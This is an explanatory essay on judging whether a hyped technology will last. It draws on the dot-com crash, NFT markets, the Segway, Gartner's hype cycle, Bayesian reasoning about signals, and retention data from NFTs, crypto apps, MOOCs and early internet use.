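# Telling Lasting Technologies from Hype Bubbles by Early Adoption Evidence

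## Lasting use, hype and price bubbles

New technologies often attract heavy promotion and a lot of money in their first years, before anyone can know how many people will use them a decade later. Some, like the internet, become part of ordinary life, while others lose most of their users when the excitement ends. People deciding early whether to buy, invest in or regulate a technology have only partial evidence: how many people use it and come back, what it does for them, what they pay, and what investors and experts think of it. Since late 2022, much of the argument over such evidence has concerned generative AI, meaning AI models that produce text, code, images or actions on request, including chatbots and agents.

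The internet and NFTs both went through a boom and a crash, but only the internet kept its users. An NFT, or non-fungible token, is a tradable record linked to an item such as a digital picture. The record is stored on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together.

Internet use in the US kept growing while technology shares crashed. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index heavy in technology companies, rose from 1,005 in August 1995 to 5,132 in March 2000, then fell to 1,185 in September 2002 (Goldfarb and Kirsch, *Bubbles and Crashes*). The share of US adults who use the internet rose from 52% in 2000 to 59% in 2002 and is now 97%, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Internet, Broadband in 2026* (2026). The United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 6.3 billion people are online, 76% of the world's population.

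*Anatomy of a Digital Bubble* (Kawai, Soska and colleagues, 2025) examines Decentraland, a virtual world whose plots of land are NFTs. The median plot sold for less than $1,000 in 2020, roughly $15,000 at the end of 2021, and $5,000 half a year later. By the end of 2023 the price was back near $1,000 and hardly anyone was trading, and by early 2025 plots sold for about $200. In the wider NFT market, about 90% fewer traders were active in early 2024 than at the 2021 peak, according to App Developer Magazine's *NFT activity continues to decline*.

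These cases differed in whether people kept using the technology, which price charts alone would not have shown. Nasdaq shares lost 77% of their value in two and a half years, and Decentraland land lost about two-thirds in six months. An observer near the bottom of the Nasdaq crash in 2002, or halfway down the NFT crash in 2022, would have seen much the same chart.

### Defining the terms

A lasting technology is one that people still use and pay for, without subsidy or hope of resale profit, about ten years after its first boom. The definition excludes subsidized use because a company can pay to attract users for a while. Goldfarb and Kirsch describe dot-com retailers that sold goods for less than they had paid to build volume, and some of their customers presumably came for the discount.

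The condition about resale matters because people will buy something they have no use for if they expect to sell it for more. Kawai and colleagues looked for this in Decentraland's land prices. In the early years, plots near the most desirable areas cost more than remote ones, as they would in a real city, so buyers seem to have cared about location even though visitors can teleport anywhere instantly. During the 2021 boom, location stopped making much difference to the price. People were buying plots the way they bought other NFTs, presumably to resell them.

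By a strict ten-year test, NFTs cannot be judged until about 2031, and generative AI until a year or two after that. NFTs still have buyers. EconoTimes' *NFT Sales Rise to $35.11 Million as Transactions Decline* (2026) reports 86,041 of them in a weekly tally from November 2026. It seems fair to say that NFTs have had little lasting use so far, though only about half of the ten years has passed.

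Hype means public expectations of a technology that exceed what anyone has shown it can do. The Segway, a self-balancing electric scooter that the inventor Dean Kamen unveiled in 2001, is a very clear example. While the design was still secret, some people guessed that it was an antigravity device. Kamen predicted that Segway would reach $1 billion in sales faster than any company in history, according to Fortune's *The Segway rolls into the sunset* (2020). The company planned to sell as many as 100,000 machines in the first 13 months, according to IPS News' *Segway, the most hyped invention since the Macintosh, ends production*. It sold about 140,000 in nearly two decades and stopped making them in 2020.

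A hyped technology can still last. Time magazine called the Segway the most hyped high-tech product since the Apple Macintosh, which Apple still sells. Hype describes a gap at one moment between what people promise of a technology and what it has been shown to do, and the technology may or may not close that gap later. NFTs mostly did not close it. Tomlin (2026), in *32 NFT predictions that aged like milk*, reviewed forecasts from the boom years and found that even the leading projects had, with few exceptions, collapsed in value, retreated from their promises or shut down.

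A price bubble is a rise and collapse in asset prices not justified by expected future profits. In February 2000, for example, the stock market valued the online toy shop eToys at $7.7 billion, more than the established chain Toys "R" Us. Yet eToys had sales of $30 million in all of 1999, and Toys "R" Us sold that much in a day. eToys closed in March 2001.

The word "expected" makes the definition hard to apply. A price can collapse because buyers were foolish or because they made a sensible bet and lost, and the two look the same in hindsight. Goldfarb and Kirsch therefore call any large rise and fall a "boom and bust episode" and keep "bubble" for episodes in which investors were fooled. Their example of the difficulty is the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), whose shares went from $43 in 1926 to $568 in 1929 and then to $15 in 1932. The buyers of 1929 may have been foolish, or they may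 have honestly overestimated the profits to come from radio.

Some financial economists deny that bubbles happen. They argue that even dot-com prices were reasonable because a share cannot fall below zero but its company could become the next Apple, so greater uncertainty about the future makes the share worth more. Goldfarb and Kirsch answer that this cannot explain why such episodes are more likely when many inexperienced investors enter the market. In practice, they identify a bubble by an influx of novices together with a popular story about the riches ahead. That seems a workable test, though not a proof. The dispute matters less to the question of lasting use than it might appear, because it concerns what buyers were thinking rather than what became of the technology.

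### Four combinations

Lasting use and a price bubble can occur together, separately or not at all, and there is a well-known technology for each combination.

| Technology | Lasting use? | Price bubble? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet | Yes | Yes | Technology shares crashed from 2000 to 2002 while the number of users kept growing |
| The laser | Yes | No | Found everyday uses, from barcode scanners to optical cables, with no boom and bust in shares |
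| NFTs | Little so far | Yes | Prices collapsed after 2021 and most traders left |
| The Segway | Little | No | Fell far short of its promised sales; production ended in 2020 |

Goldfarb and Kirsch, who studied 58 major innovations, found no boom and bust around the laser. They also found no single event that fixed investors' attention on it and no persuasive story about how entrepreneurs would profit from it. A technology can evidently become indispensable without much excitement among stock investors.

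A technology can have a "no" in the bubble column even if expectations for it were inflated. Goldfarb and Kirsch point out that a market bubble needs a tradable asset. Segway was a private company, so members of the public who believed in it had no shares to bid up. If it had listed in 2001, its bubble entry in the last row of the table might be different.

The Segway row depends on two other unstated judgements, one of which is about scale. Lasting use is a matter of degree, and it makes sense to measure it against what promoters and investors were counting on. Police forces and security firms did use the Segway, and the company's president, quoted in Information Age's *RIP Segway 2001-2020* (2020), said it became "a staple in security and law enforcement" in its first decade. It lasted in the most literal sense, since police forces were still buying it ten years after its launch. But Kamen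 had promised to change how people in general moved about, and at $5,000 each the machines never came close.

The other judgement is what counts as the technology. IEEE Spectrum's *The Segway is dead but its technology and vision lives on* credits Kamen with foreseeing a need for flexible city transport long before shared bicycles and electric scooters became common. Small electric vehicles outlasted the Segway, just as online shopping outlasted eToys. Anyone making a forecast about generative AI has to make this judgement first, because a particular chatbot or company could disappear while people go on using similar AI models every day.

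### Use and money

People can keep using a technology even if those who paid to build it never get their money back. The number of internet users multiplied after 2000, but the Nasdaq did not regain its inflation-adjusted peak until January 2018, and eToys' shareholders were left with almost nothing.

*Kindleberger Cycles & Economic Growth* (Morck, 2021) argues that society can gain when investors lose in this way. Much of the benefit of an invention goes to people other than the inventor, because competitors copy it and customers get more from it than they pay. Morck puts the return to society at several times the return to the innovators themselves. Investors who consider only their own profit will therefore spend too little on innovation. A stock market mania brings a large amount of capital to a fashionable technology, which may make up some of the shortfall even though the last investors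 to arrive earn poor returns. If Morck is right, a technology can be well worth building even when its investors lose heavily. The argument does not show that any particular mania benefited society, and it would be hard to make for virtual land.

Investors' returns also depend on when they buy. Kawai and colleagues found that early owners of Decentraland plots made more than $10,000 on average for each plot they sold, while people who joined later typically made nothing or lost around $1,000 a plot. So some investors can make large profits from a technology that hardly anyone ends up using. A question about whether investors will profit therefore needs to specify which investors and when they bought.

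### What makes a signal informative

To judge whether a new technology's fast growth is evidence that it will last, one has to look at technologies that failed as well as those that lasted. Goldfarb and Kirsch offer a comparison with racehorses. Someone who studied every winner of the Triple Crown, the three great American races, might find that most of them ate more oats and grains than vegetables. That would be no reason to change any horse's diet, because the horses that came last may have eaten the same.

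An early signal about a technology is informative only if it appears more often among lasting technologies than among failures. Fast growth is weak evidence when failures show it as well as successes. The internet grew fast, but so did NFT trading, and eToys' chief executive boasted that revenues were rising 40% a month about a year before the company closed.

The likelihood ratio makes this exact. It is the share of lasting technologies that show a signal, divided by the share of failed ones that show it. A standard result in probability, Bayes' rule, then gives the effect of seeing the signal:

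posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 20% chance means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Prior odds are the odds before seeing the signal, and posterior odds are the odds after seeing it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of heavily promoted technologies last, and that a certain signal appears in 80% of those that last and 40% of those that fail. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 40, or 2. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.25 by 2 gives odds of 0.5, so a technology with the signal has a 33% chance of lasting. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 technologies, 16 of the 20 that last show the signal, as do 32 of the 80 that fail, so 16 of the 48 technologies with the signal last, or one in three.

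In this example, a technology with the signal is still twice as likely to fail as to last, even though four-fifths of all successes have the signal. Failures are so much more common that the minority of them with the signal outnumber the successes. Only 4 of the 52 technologies without the signal last, so its absence lowers a technology's chance of lasting from 20% to about 8%.

A signal is most informative when it is much more common among successes than among failures, even if few successes show it. If 95% of lasting technologies and 90% of failures showed a signal (these figures are also invented), seeing it would raise the probability that a technology lasts from 20% to only 21%. A rarer signal, present in 30% of lasting technologies and 5% of failures, would raise it from 20% to 60%.

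A forecaster can multiply the likelihood ratios of several signals only if, among lasting technologies and also among failures, each signal is equally likely to appear whether or not the others do. Three such signals, each with a ratio of 2, would raise the chance that a technology will last from 20% to 67%. But excited press coverage, a rising share price and a rush of new start-ups often have the same cause. If these three always appear together, they count as one signal and raise the chance only to 33%.

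The prior and the likelihood ratio are both hard to estimate in practice. The prior should come from a base rate, which is how often technologies lasted among comparable past cases (the reference class). Estimating the likelihood ratio requires good records of failures, but people keep better records of technologies that succeeded. A signal can also have different likelihood ratios for lasting use and for investors' returns. The growing number of Americans online in 2000 was a good sign for the internet, but it did not protect people who bought the Nasdaq that March from losses.

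Six kinds of evidence become available in a technology's first years. Usage and retention figures show how many people use it and how many of those who started at a given time still use it later. Controlled experiments measure how much difference the tool makes by comparing people who have it with similar people who do not. Productivity data show whether firms and whole economies get more output from the same amount of work after adopting it. Comparing revenue with investment shows how much customers are paying relative to what the builders have spent. A share price shows what investors will pay today for a claim on future profits, and expert opinion shows what informed people expect to happen.

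## How often hyped technologies last

The base rate at which hyped technologies last has to come from a list made during the hype, before anyone knew the outcomes. The best-known list comes from Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on which technologies to buy. Since 1995 it has published charts that place technologies along a curve called the hype cycle. The curve rises steeply with early excitement, falls when the technology disappoints, and then climbs more slowly to a plateau of ordinary use.

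Enthusiasts often cite the curve when a technology falls out of favour, because it suggests a comeback is on the way. The strength of that argument depends on how many technologies have come back.

### Gartner's hype cycle

Jackie Fenn drew the first hype cycle during her first year as a Gartner analyst. She meant it to warn buyers that excitement about a technology tends to run well ahead of its usefulness. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) describes five phases.

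| Phase | What typically happens |
|---|---|
| Technology trigger | A breakthrough, demonstration or press release attracts attention, usually before there is a usable product |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Start-ups multiply and the press is excited, but hardly anyone has adopted the technology |
| Trough of disillusionment | Early products disappoint, the press turns negative or loses interest, and some suppliers fail or merge |
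| Slope of enlightenment | Companies learn what the technology is good for and suppliers release better versions; adoption often starts well below 5% of the potential market |
| Plateau of productivity | Mainstream adoption begins, typically once about 30% of the intended users have the technology |

The hype cycle joins two simpler curves, as Pollock and Williams (2026) explain in *After Hype*, a study of technology analysts that draws on interviews with Fenn and her colleagues. One is a bell curve of enthusiasm, which rises and then falls. The other is an S-curve of performance, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. A technology that never got much better would have only the bell curve, so its line would fall and stay down. Yet Gartner puts every technology on the same curve, with the recovery drawn in, though by 2018 it had a separate label for technologies it expected to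 become obsolete before reaching the plateau.

Gartner's analysts decide together where each technology goes on the Hype Cycle. Linden and Fenn say the analysts look mostly at the amount of hype in the early phases and give more weight to performance and adoption later. The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'* lists share trading, media mentions and client enquiries among the things they consider. Pollock and Williams quote one analyst who said that 50 or 60 people might argue over a single chart, and another who called the final position a "judgment call". The August 2024 chart had 25 technologies, and Gartner (2024) judged that generative AI had passed the peak.

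Gartner's charts record what a group of well-informed people thought at the time, which makes them valuable for estimating base rates. They are much less useful as measurements because nobody outside Gartner can repeat the procedure and check the result.

### Attempts to test the cycle

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, reviewed Gartner's energy industry charts from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. They compared Gartner's account of three of these technologies (tidal power, solar panels, and power plants that turn coal into gas before burning it) with the number of news articles and online searches about each. They strongly criticized Gartner's approach and urged the firm to adopt a mathematical model to quantify its placements.

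Their test bears on whether Gartner tracks public attention accurately, but three technologies and seven years of charts are too few to give a base rate for lasting use. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's own records for the pattern of peak, disappointment and recovery, and found inconsistencies in those records. Jari Kaivo-Oja's 2020 study covered 151 technologies, but it also relied on Gartner's placements, so any errors in Gartner's judgement carry over into its results.

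In 2016 Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, looked for a review of how the technologies on Gartner's old hype cycle charts had turned out, found nothing useful, and did one himself. *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), which Machine Learning Times reprinted in part, covers the charts from the first one, in 1995, onward. Mullany concluded that the typical technology does not follow the cycle. A blog post, *Worth Reading* (2020), lists some of his other conclusions, including that many technologies die, others progress without attracting attention, and major ones went unnoticed even as they became mainstream. His firm, Icon Ventures, wrote that Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well".

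The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (August 2024) extended Mullany's work with more Gartner data and its own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and disappointment to wide use, and that six in ten of those that reach the disappointment stage do not recover.

The first of these figures is the share of technologies that completed the whole cycle, not the share that succeeded. It excludes technologies that became popular without a slump, and the article gives several examples, including cloud computing and social media. Suppose both figures describe the same 100 technologies, and that recovering from the trough means reaching wide use. If 20 completed the cycle, and those 20 were four-tenths of all that entered the trough, then 50 entered it and 30 never recovered. The other 50 had no slump. Some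 of them became widely used and others presumably did not, but the article does not give the split.

This estimate is rough, but it is the most useful one available. The article does not list the technologies or define wide use, so readers cannot check the count. The Economist also quotes Ethan Mollick, who studies innovation at the University of Pennsylvania, as saying that data about moods cannot support very definite conclusions.

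### Why the counts are hard to settle

Linden and Fenn wrote that most technologies conform to the hype cycle, because human nature stays the same even as technologies change. The Economist found that the full cycle is rare. Their findings differ partly because The Economist counted only technologies that went through the stages in order, while Linden and Fenn allow exceptions. "Fast-track" technologies such as text messaging skip the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies alternate repeatedly between enthusiasm and disappointment, "ghost" technologies work but stay in the trough for lack of demand, and others become extinct when a competitor replaces them. With that many exceptions, the theory is compatible with almost any history.

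Changes in what names refer to also make it harder to count which technologies lasted. Linden and Fenn give the example of push technology, which sends information to users without their asking for it. It stopped being a separate category when other products absorbed it. Someone searching later charts for the name would find nothing and might record a failure, although the function survived. With artificial intelligence, the name survived while the technology changed. The Economist counts AI among the technologies that had booms and slumps for decades without reaching the final stage, starting with the excitement over the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. ELIZA had almost nothing in common with a modern language model, so a researcher could count AI as a single technology that took sixty years or as several failures followed by something new.

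Technologies also leave the charts for reasons unrelated to their success. An analyst told Pollock and Williams that Gartner had begun limiting technologies to three years on a chart to make room for new entries. Linden and Fenn put the normal time to complete the cycle at five to eight years, so under this limit a typical technology would leave the chart before anyone could see how it turned out. When Gartner dropped "big data" from one of its charts, some commentators took it as a sign that the technology was progressing more slowly than expected, and people in the industry were dismayed.

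The number of recoveries also depends on how success is defined. Gartner's plateau starts when roughly 30% of the target audience has adopted a technology, but that audience can be everyone with a telephone or a few hundred network operators. A technology can also be in two phases at once. In 2003 Linden and Fenn placed speech recognition on the slope in call centres but still in the trough on desktop computers, so a researcher counting recoveries that year could have included it or left it out.

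The hardest problem is deciding when to give up on a technology. Linden and Fenn describe "long-fuse" technologies that take one or two decades, and Gartner's Mark Raskino later gave an estimate of 10 to 30 years in The Irish Times. A technology that has spent twelve years in the trough may have failed, or it may just be slow. Linden and Fenn listed video on demand among the ghosts in 2003, but by the early 2020s video streaming was a $70 billion business. Any count made in 2003 would have included it among the technologies that did not recover, and some of The Economist's six in ten may also recover later.

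### A guide to moods

Some defenders of the hype cycle would say that these tests miss the point, because the curve describes how people feel about technologies and was never much of a forecast. In *More than the Hype*, the technology consultant Armour (2017) argues that a technology's path along the curve has less to do with its maturity than with ordinary human behaviour. People overestimate new things at first and underestimate them later, a pattern he likens to well-known models of how people cope with loss and change. He sees the chart as a checkpoint where managers can ask whether a technology will be worth something to the business or whether everyone has been carried away by excitement.

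Linden and Fenn similarly advised companies not to buy a technology just because it is fashionable, or ignore one just because it has gone out of fashion. They recommended other methods for ranking technologies, and said the chart was most useful for explaining why a company's planners might disagree with the newspapers.

That advice is sound even if most technologies don't recover. If about four in ten come back from a slump, it would be foolish to write them all off or to count on any one of them. The chart can also help a buyer who already knows the technology well explain to colleagues why the press has turned so gloomy about it.

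The defence has limits, however. Gartner currently tells clients that its method gives a view of how a technology "will evolve over time", which is a forecast. Even as a description of moods, the curve fits only some cases, since on the arithmetic above about half of The Economist's technologies never had a slump. And predicting that a technology will recover after people sour on it requires evidence about the technology itself, such as whether it is improving and whether its remaining users find it worth paying for.

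### Whether recent technologies have delivered less

A base rate from past decades is a good guide only if new technologies are about as likely to succeed as old ones. Jeffrey Funk, a consultant on the economics of new technologies, has argued that they are not. In *Blinded by the Hype* (June 2022), Vinsel and Funk accept that the dot-com boom involved plenty of hype but say it rested on real advances. They thought the technologies of the following decade were mostly hype.

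Vinsel and Funk's main evidence is the size of markets, because people buy things they find useful. By 2000, e-commerce brought in $446 billion in 2020 dollars, internet hardware $315 billion and internet software $282 billion. The newer technologies had far smaller markets. Video streaming brought in $70 billion, big data $46 billion, artificial intelligence $17 billion, virtual reality $16 billion and blockchain $1.9 billion. The proportion of start-ups that were unprofitable in the year before they went public also rose, from about 20% in the early 1980s to more than 80% by the time of the article. Vinsel and Funk predicted that the bubble would leave little behind when it burst, unlike the dot-com crash, which left Amazon.

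The market figures are harder to compare than they appear. The e-commerce figure presumably includes the price of goods bought online, whereas the AI figure excludes the value of what customers made with AI. Some of the internet hardware went to telecoms companies that were laying cable with investors' money. Those sales show that investors were confident in 2000, not that users were getting their money's worth.

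Events since 2022 have supported some of Vinsel and Funk's argument. They called NFTs and blockchain-based web services among the "saddest technologies yet", and most NFT traders have since left. But they also expected Uber, which had then lost $29.5 billion in total, to keep raising fares until only the well-to-do could afford it, and they thought bankruptcy a growing possibility for companies of its kind. Uber instead reported its first annual operating profit for 2023. Heavy early losses are a doubtful sign of failure, since Amazon, their example of a valuable survivor, did not make a full-year profit until 2003.

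The argument has held up worst for artificial intelligence. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months after the article appeared, and hundreds of millions of people have since started using chatbots. Vinsel and Funk's view was still defensible in August 2024, when The Economist reported census figures showing that only 5.1% of American companies used AI to produce goods and services, slightly fewer than earlier that year. But the $17 billion market in their article consisted of older kinds of AI, and its size was a poor guide to what came next. Growth in use does not settle their broader complaint about productivity, or show that AI companies will earn back what they have spent.

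Vinsel and Funk seem to have been right about several technologies on their list and wrong about the most important one. Their article is a reason to be careful with old base rates, but it does not show that the share of hyped technologies that last has fallen. A wave with many failures and one very large success could be typical. The dot-com boom also produced many failures.

### From memory to a base rate

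The hype cycle feels so familiar even though only a fifth of technologies follow it. Mullany blamed hindsight, which leads people to remember their past predictions as better than they were, and survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that are still around.

Gartner's first hype cycle chart, from 1995, included speech recognition, which took decades longer to mature than people expected, and emergent computing, which Mullany's article describes as having vanished from public consciousness. Someone who tries today to recall what people were excited about in 1995 may well think of speech recognition, because they talk to their phone, but they are very unlikely to think of emergent computing. If they then count how many of the technologies they remember eventually succeeded, they will find that nearly all of them did. The railways and the internet are the usual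 illustrations of the hype cycle for much the same reason, since they also lasted and people remember them.

Using Gartner's old charts instead of memory removes much of this bias, since the charts still show the failures. But the charts are incomplete, because Gartner chooses technologies it thinks will interest its corporate clients and can overlook important ones. An analyst admitted to Pollock and Williams that the firm had missed the significance of the smartphone, which appeared on the slope of enlightenment in 2006 without having been through a peak. Omissions like this make the success rate of new technologies in general look lower than it was. They affect the success rate of hyped technologies less, provided the omitted technologies received little hype.

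By The Economist's figures, a technology that has already been through a boom and a slump has about a 40% chance of reaching wide use. Small changes in the counting affect this estimate a lot. In the earlier example, 20 of the 50 technologies that entered the trough recovered. If five of the other 30 are merely slow, like video on demand, the rate rises to 50%, and if five of the 20 recoveries reached only a small niche, it falls to 30%. Any rate between 30% and 50% seems defensible.

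The range is much wider for a technology that Gartner has just put on a chart and that has not slumped so far. At least 20 of the 100 reached wide use. If all 50 that avoided the trough also reached it, the total would be 70. The true figure is presumably well inside those limits, because some technologies fade without first raising high expectations. Both ranges refer to wide use, which is easier to achieve than ten years of use without subsidy, so the rates for lasting technologies should be somewhat lower. Goldfarb and Kirsch assembled their set of 58 innovations to study booms in share prices, so it does not narrow the range. The appropriate rate for generative AI depends on which past technologies it most resembles.

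A forecast depends heavily on the base rate it starts from. A signal with a likelihood ratio of 2, as in the earlier invented example, would raise a 40% chance of success to 57% and a 70% chance to 82%.

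## Usage and retention in earlier technology booms

Usage figures are usually the first evidence that could move a forecast away from its base rate. The most common figure, the total number of people who have signed up, can only rise, because it includes people who tried the product once and never came back. Measuring retention requires following the same users over time.

### How a retention curve works

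A cohort is all the users who started in the same period, such as everyone who joined in March. A retention curve shows the share of a cohort still active after one month, two months and so on. Analysts call the share of users lost in a given period churn. The curve starts at 100% and usually drops steeply, because many people try a new product out of curiosity. The level after that drop matters more. If the curve flattens, some users have found a reason to keep the product, but if it keeps falling, nearly everyone will eventually leave.

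The number of active users at any time comes from adding up the cohorts:

active users = sum over all cohorts of (cohort size × share still active)

Suppose two services each gain 100,000 users a month for a year, after which sign-ups stop. The first keeps 40% of each month's new users from their second month on. The second loses half its users every month.

| Month | Sign-ups so far (each service) | Active users, first service | Active users, second service |
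|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200,000 | 140,000 | 150,000 |
| 6 | 600,000 | 300,000 | 197,000 |
| 12 | 1,200,000 | 540,000 | 200,000 |
| 18 | 1,200,000 | 480,000 | 3,000 |

At month 12, the first service has 540,000 users: the 100,000 newest plus 40,000 from each of the eleven earlier cohorts. Six months later, each of the twelve cohorts has 40,000 users left, for a total of 480,000. The second service's user count has halved six times over the same six months, leaving it with almost no users. Both services had the same number of sign-ups throughout, and in month 2 the second had more users because it had kept 50% of its first cohort, while the first had kept only 40%.

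Fast growth can hide this kind of churn. If the second service's sign-ups doubled every month, its active users would soon be doubling too, and about three-quarters of them would be in their first month.

Outsiders rarely see cohort data, but they can roughly estimate retention by dividing the increase in active users between two dates by the number of people who joined in that period. From month 6 to month 12, the first service gained 40 active users for every 100 people who joined, which matches the level where its retention curve flattens, while the second gained less than one. This method overstates retention when sign-ups are accelerating, because the newest users have not had time to leave.

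### NFT traders

Blockchains record every NFT sale, so researchers can see who kept trading. In *A Deep Dive into NFT Whales*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) followed 430,000 accounts that traded in 91 leading NFT collections between January 2021 and February 2022. From August 2021 to February 2022, the number of accounts that had ever traded rose from 117,000 to 430,000. The number that traded in a given month rose only from about 87,000 to 100,000, or roughly four more active traders for every 100 newcomers.

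The decline was steepest among small holders, whom Kim and colleagues define as the bottom 90% of accounts by the value of their NFTs. The share of them who traded fell from 72% in August 2021 to 20% in February 2022. Those still trading made two transactions a month on average, down from seven.

Part of this drop occurs because accounts enter the data by trading, so newcomers are always active in their first month, and August 2021 had a rush of them. Among accounts that had first traded in an earlier month, about half traded in August, 26% in January 2022 and 18% in February. That share had already roughly halved by January, when the dollar value of NFT trading peaked.

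Observers would have found it hard to be sure of this at the time. The share of existing accounts that traded had also been about 26% in April 2021, when average prices had fallen by nearly 70%, but it recovered that summer. People would also look inactive in these data if they had moved to a collection outside the 91 or bought a picture to keep.

Dollar volume gave a much more favourable impression. Fortune (2022) reported estimates from Chainalysis, a blockchain data firm, that people sent $40 billion to NFT marketplaces in 2021 and another $37 billion in the first four months of 2022, almost three times the monthly rate of the year before. By September 2022, monthly volume was 97% below its January peak, according to Carpenter (2022), in *The NFT market is in shambles. Here’s what could come next*. *Trading volume on top NFT marketplace OpenSea down 99% in USD* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2022)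 reports a larger fall, but it exaggerates the decline because it compares late August with 1 May, a record day with $2.7 billion of trades on OpenSea alone.

Much of the volume was also fake. Wash trading means trading with oneself or a partner to make a market look busy. Barbon and Ranaldo (2023), in *NFT Bubbles*, report estimates for the five largest marketplaces from February 2021 to February 2023. The method flags a trade if it shows any of four warning signs:

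- the same wallet (a blockchain account) is both buyer and seller
- two wallets pass an NFT back and forth
- one wallet buys the same NFT three or more times
- the buyer's and seller's wallets got their first funds from the same source, or one funded the other

The method flagged 2% of dollar volume as wash trading on OpenSea, the largest marketplace, and 98% on LooksRare, the second largest. Across all five marketplaces, wash trading made up about 45% of dollar volume but about 1% of trades. The flagged trades on LooksRare averaged nearly $1 million each, so a small number of people could make the whole market look twice its real size.

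Other estimates are much lower. *A Game of NFTs* (2022) confirmed $3.4 billion of wash trading, while Barbon and Ranaldo report about $30 billion. Most of the gap seems to come from coverage, since the lower estimate included only about $3.9 billion of LooksRare's trading, though it classed 85% of that as fake. *NFT Wash Trading* (von Wachter, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) found at most $149.5 million in the 52 largest collections and argued that the practice might be less common than people in the industry thought. Its data stop in November 2021, shortly before wash trading surged.

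Counts of active wallets are harder to inflate that much, although one person can own several. The data firm NonFungible, cited by App Developer Magazine, counted 1.9 million at the end of 2021, about a million a year later and 213,000 a year after that. The count depends heavily on the definition of "active". Consensys (2022), a blockchain software company, presumably counted over a much shorter period, since it reported only 31,000 in July 2022 and 12,000 in October. Both series fell sharply, but the numbers in one can't be meaningfully compared with those in the other.

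CoinGeek describes 2024 as the worst year for NFTs since 2020, yet the daily number of wallets using blockchain applications of all kinds rose nearly sixfold that year, to 24.6 million. A general move away from blockchains therefore does not explain why NFT traders left.

### Crypto apps and the price of Bitcoin

A rise in active users is a good sign only if the product itself attracts them. *Crypto trading and Bitcoin prices* (Auer, Cornelli and colleagues, 2022), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, draws on data from more than 200 cryptocurrency trading apps in 95 countries. Between August 2015 and the market's peak in November 2021, the average number of daily users rose from 119,000 to more than 32.5 million, while the price of Bitcoin, the largest cryptocurrency, rose from $250 to $69,000.

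User numbers followed the price of Bitcoin closely, with a lag of about two months. Rising prices may have attracted new users, or new users may have pushed the price up by buying Bitcoin. To separate the two, Auer and colleagues looked at two events that moved the price for reasons other than new users' purchases. In 2021 China cracked down on Bitcoin mining, the computing work that keeps Bitcoin's ledger running. The price fell 39%, and the inflow of new users outside China slowed by 30%. In January 2022 unrest in Kazakhstan, another centre of mining, helped push the price down 19%, and the inflow outside Kazakhstan slowed by 15%.

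News of a crackdown might have scared some people off by itself, so the test does not fully isolate the effect of price. But neither event made a trading app less useful to someone in Canada, and it is hard to explain both slowdowns without the price. In a separate statistical model, a jump in users also raised the price for about a month, which would have attracted still more users.

Nearly three-quarters of users had downloaded their first crypto app when Bitcoin cost more than $20,000. By October 2022 the price had fallen below that, so any of them who bought Bitcoin on the day of the download and kept it were losing money. A BIS follow-up found that trading rose markedly after two of the industry's biggest collapses, those of the Terra/Luna cryptocurrencies and the FTX exchange, as large investors sold and small ones bought.

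These data count active users without following cohorts, so they do not show how many users who joined in the 2017 boom were still active in 2020. They do suggest checking whether use rises and falls with the price of something users hope to resell. NFT trading fails this check for much the same reason as the crypto apps. Internet use mostly passes, because hardly any users in 1999 hoped to resell their internet access at a profit.

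### Online university courses

In 2012 many people expected massive open online courses, or MOOCs, to transform higher education. Leading universities taught them, and anyone could take them free. In *The MOOC Pivot*, Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente (2019) analysed all the courses that Harvard and MIT had offered on edX, the platform the two universities founded. Their data include a full set of early retention curves, which is very rare. Each row below shows, for learners who joined in one year, the share who took a course again in later years.

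| Joined | New learners | 1 year later | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 192,000 | 38% | 24% | 19% | 11% | 8% |
| 2013–14 | 756,000 | 27% | 19% | 10% | 7% | |
| 2014–15 | 631,000 | 23% | 10% | 6% | | |
| 2015–16 | 1,109,000 | 12% | 8% | | | |
| 2016–17 | 531,000 | 10% | | | | |

Retention did not level off in any cohort. Later cohorts also kept a smaller share of their learners than earlier ones had at the same age, perhaps because the keenest people had joined first. Total learners rose from about 830,000 in 2013–14 to a peak of 1.4 million in 2015–16, when 77% of them were new. The number of newcomers then halved, and the total fell with it. Although about 2.8 million people joined from 2013–14 to 2017–18, there were slightly fewer active learners at the end of that period than at the start.

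Anyone with access to the data could have seen by mid-2015, a year before the total peaked, that the second cohort was returning at a much lower rate than the first.

Learners who didn't take another course may have learned what they wanted from the first, but most did not finish even one. Only 5% of those who opened a course in 2013–14 completed it, and by 2017–18 the figure was 3%. Among people who had paid for a certificate, about half finished. Some who didn't finish may have got all they wanted from a few free lectures, which would be a real benefit but much less than a university education.

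MOOC companies turned to selling online master's degrees. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente expected the courses to survive in niches, mainly for already well-educated people. This makes MOOCs a disappointment like the Segway.

### People who gave up the internet

Internet retention looked very poor in the mid-1990s. Katz and Aspden (1998) reported in *Internet dropouts in the USA* that nearly as many Americans had stopped using the internet as were using it. Katz, Rice and Aspden (2001) brought together four national telephone surveys in *The Internet, 1995-2000*. The last column below is the number of former users divided by the number of people who had ever been online.

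| Survey | Current users | Former users | Never used it | Quitters among all who had tried it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 8% | 8% | 84% | 50% |
| November 1996 | 19% | 11% | 70% | 37% |
| November 1997 | 30% | 10% | 60% | 25% |
| March 2000 | 65% | 11.5% | 23.4% | 15% |

Half of the people who had tried the internet by October 1995 had stopped using it. By this measure, the internet had worse retention than NFTs did in August 2021, when only about a quarter of the accounts that had ever traded NFTs made no trades during the month.

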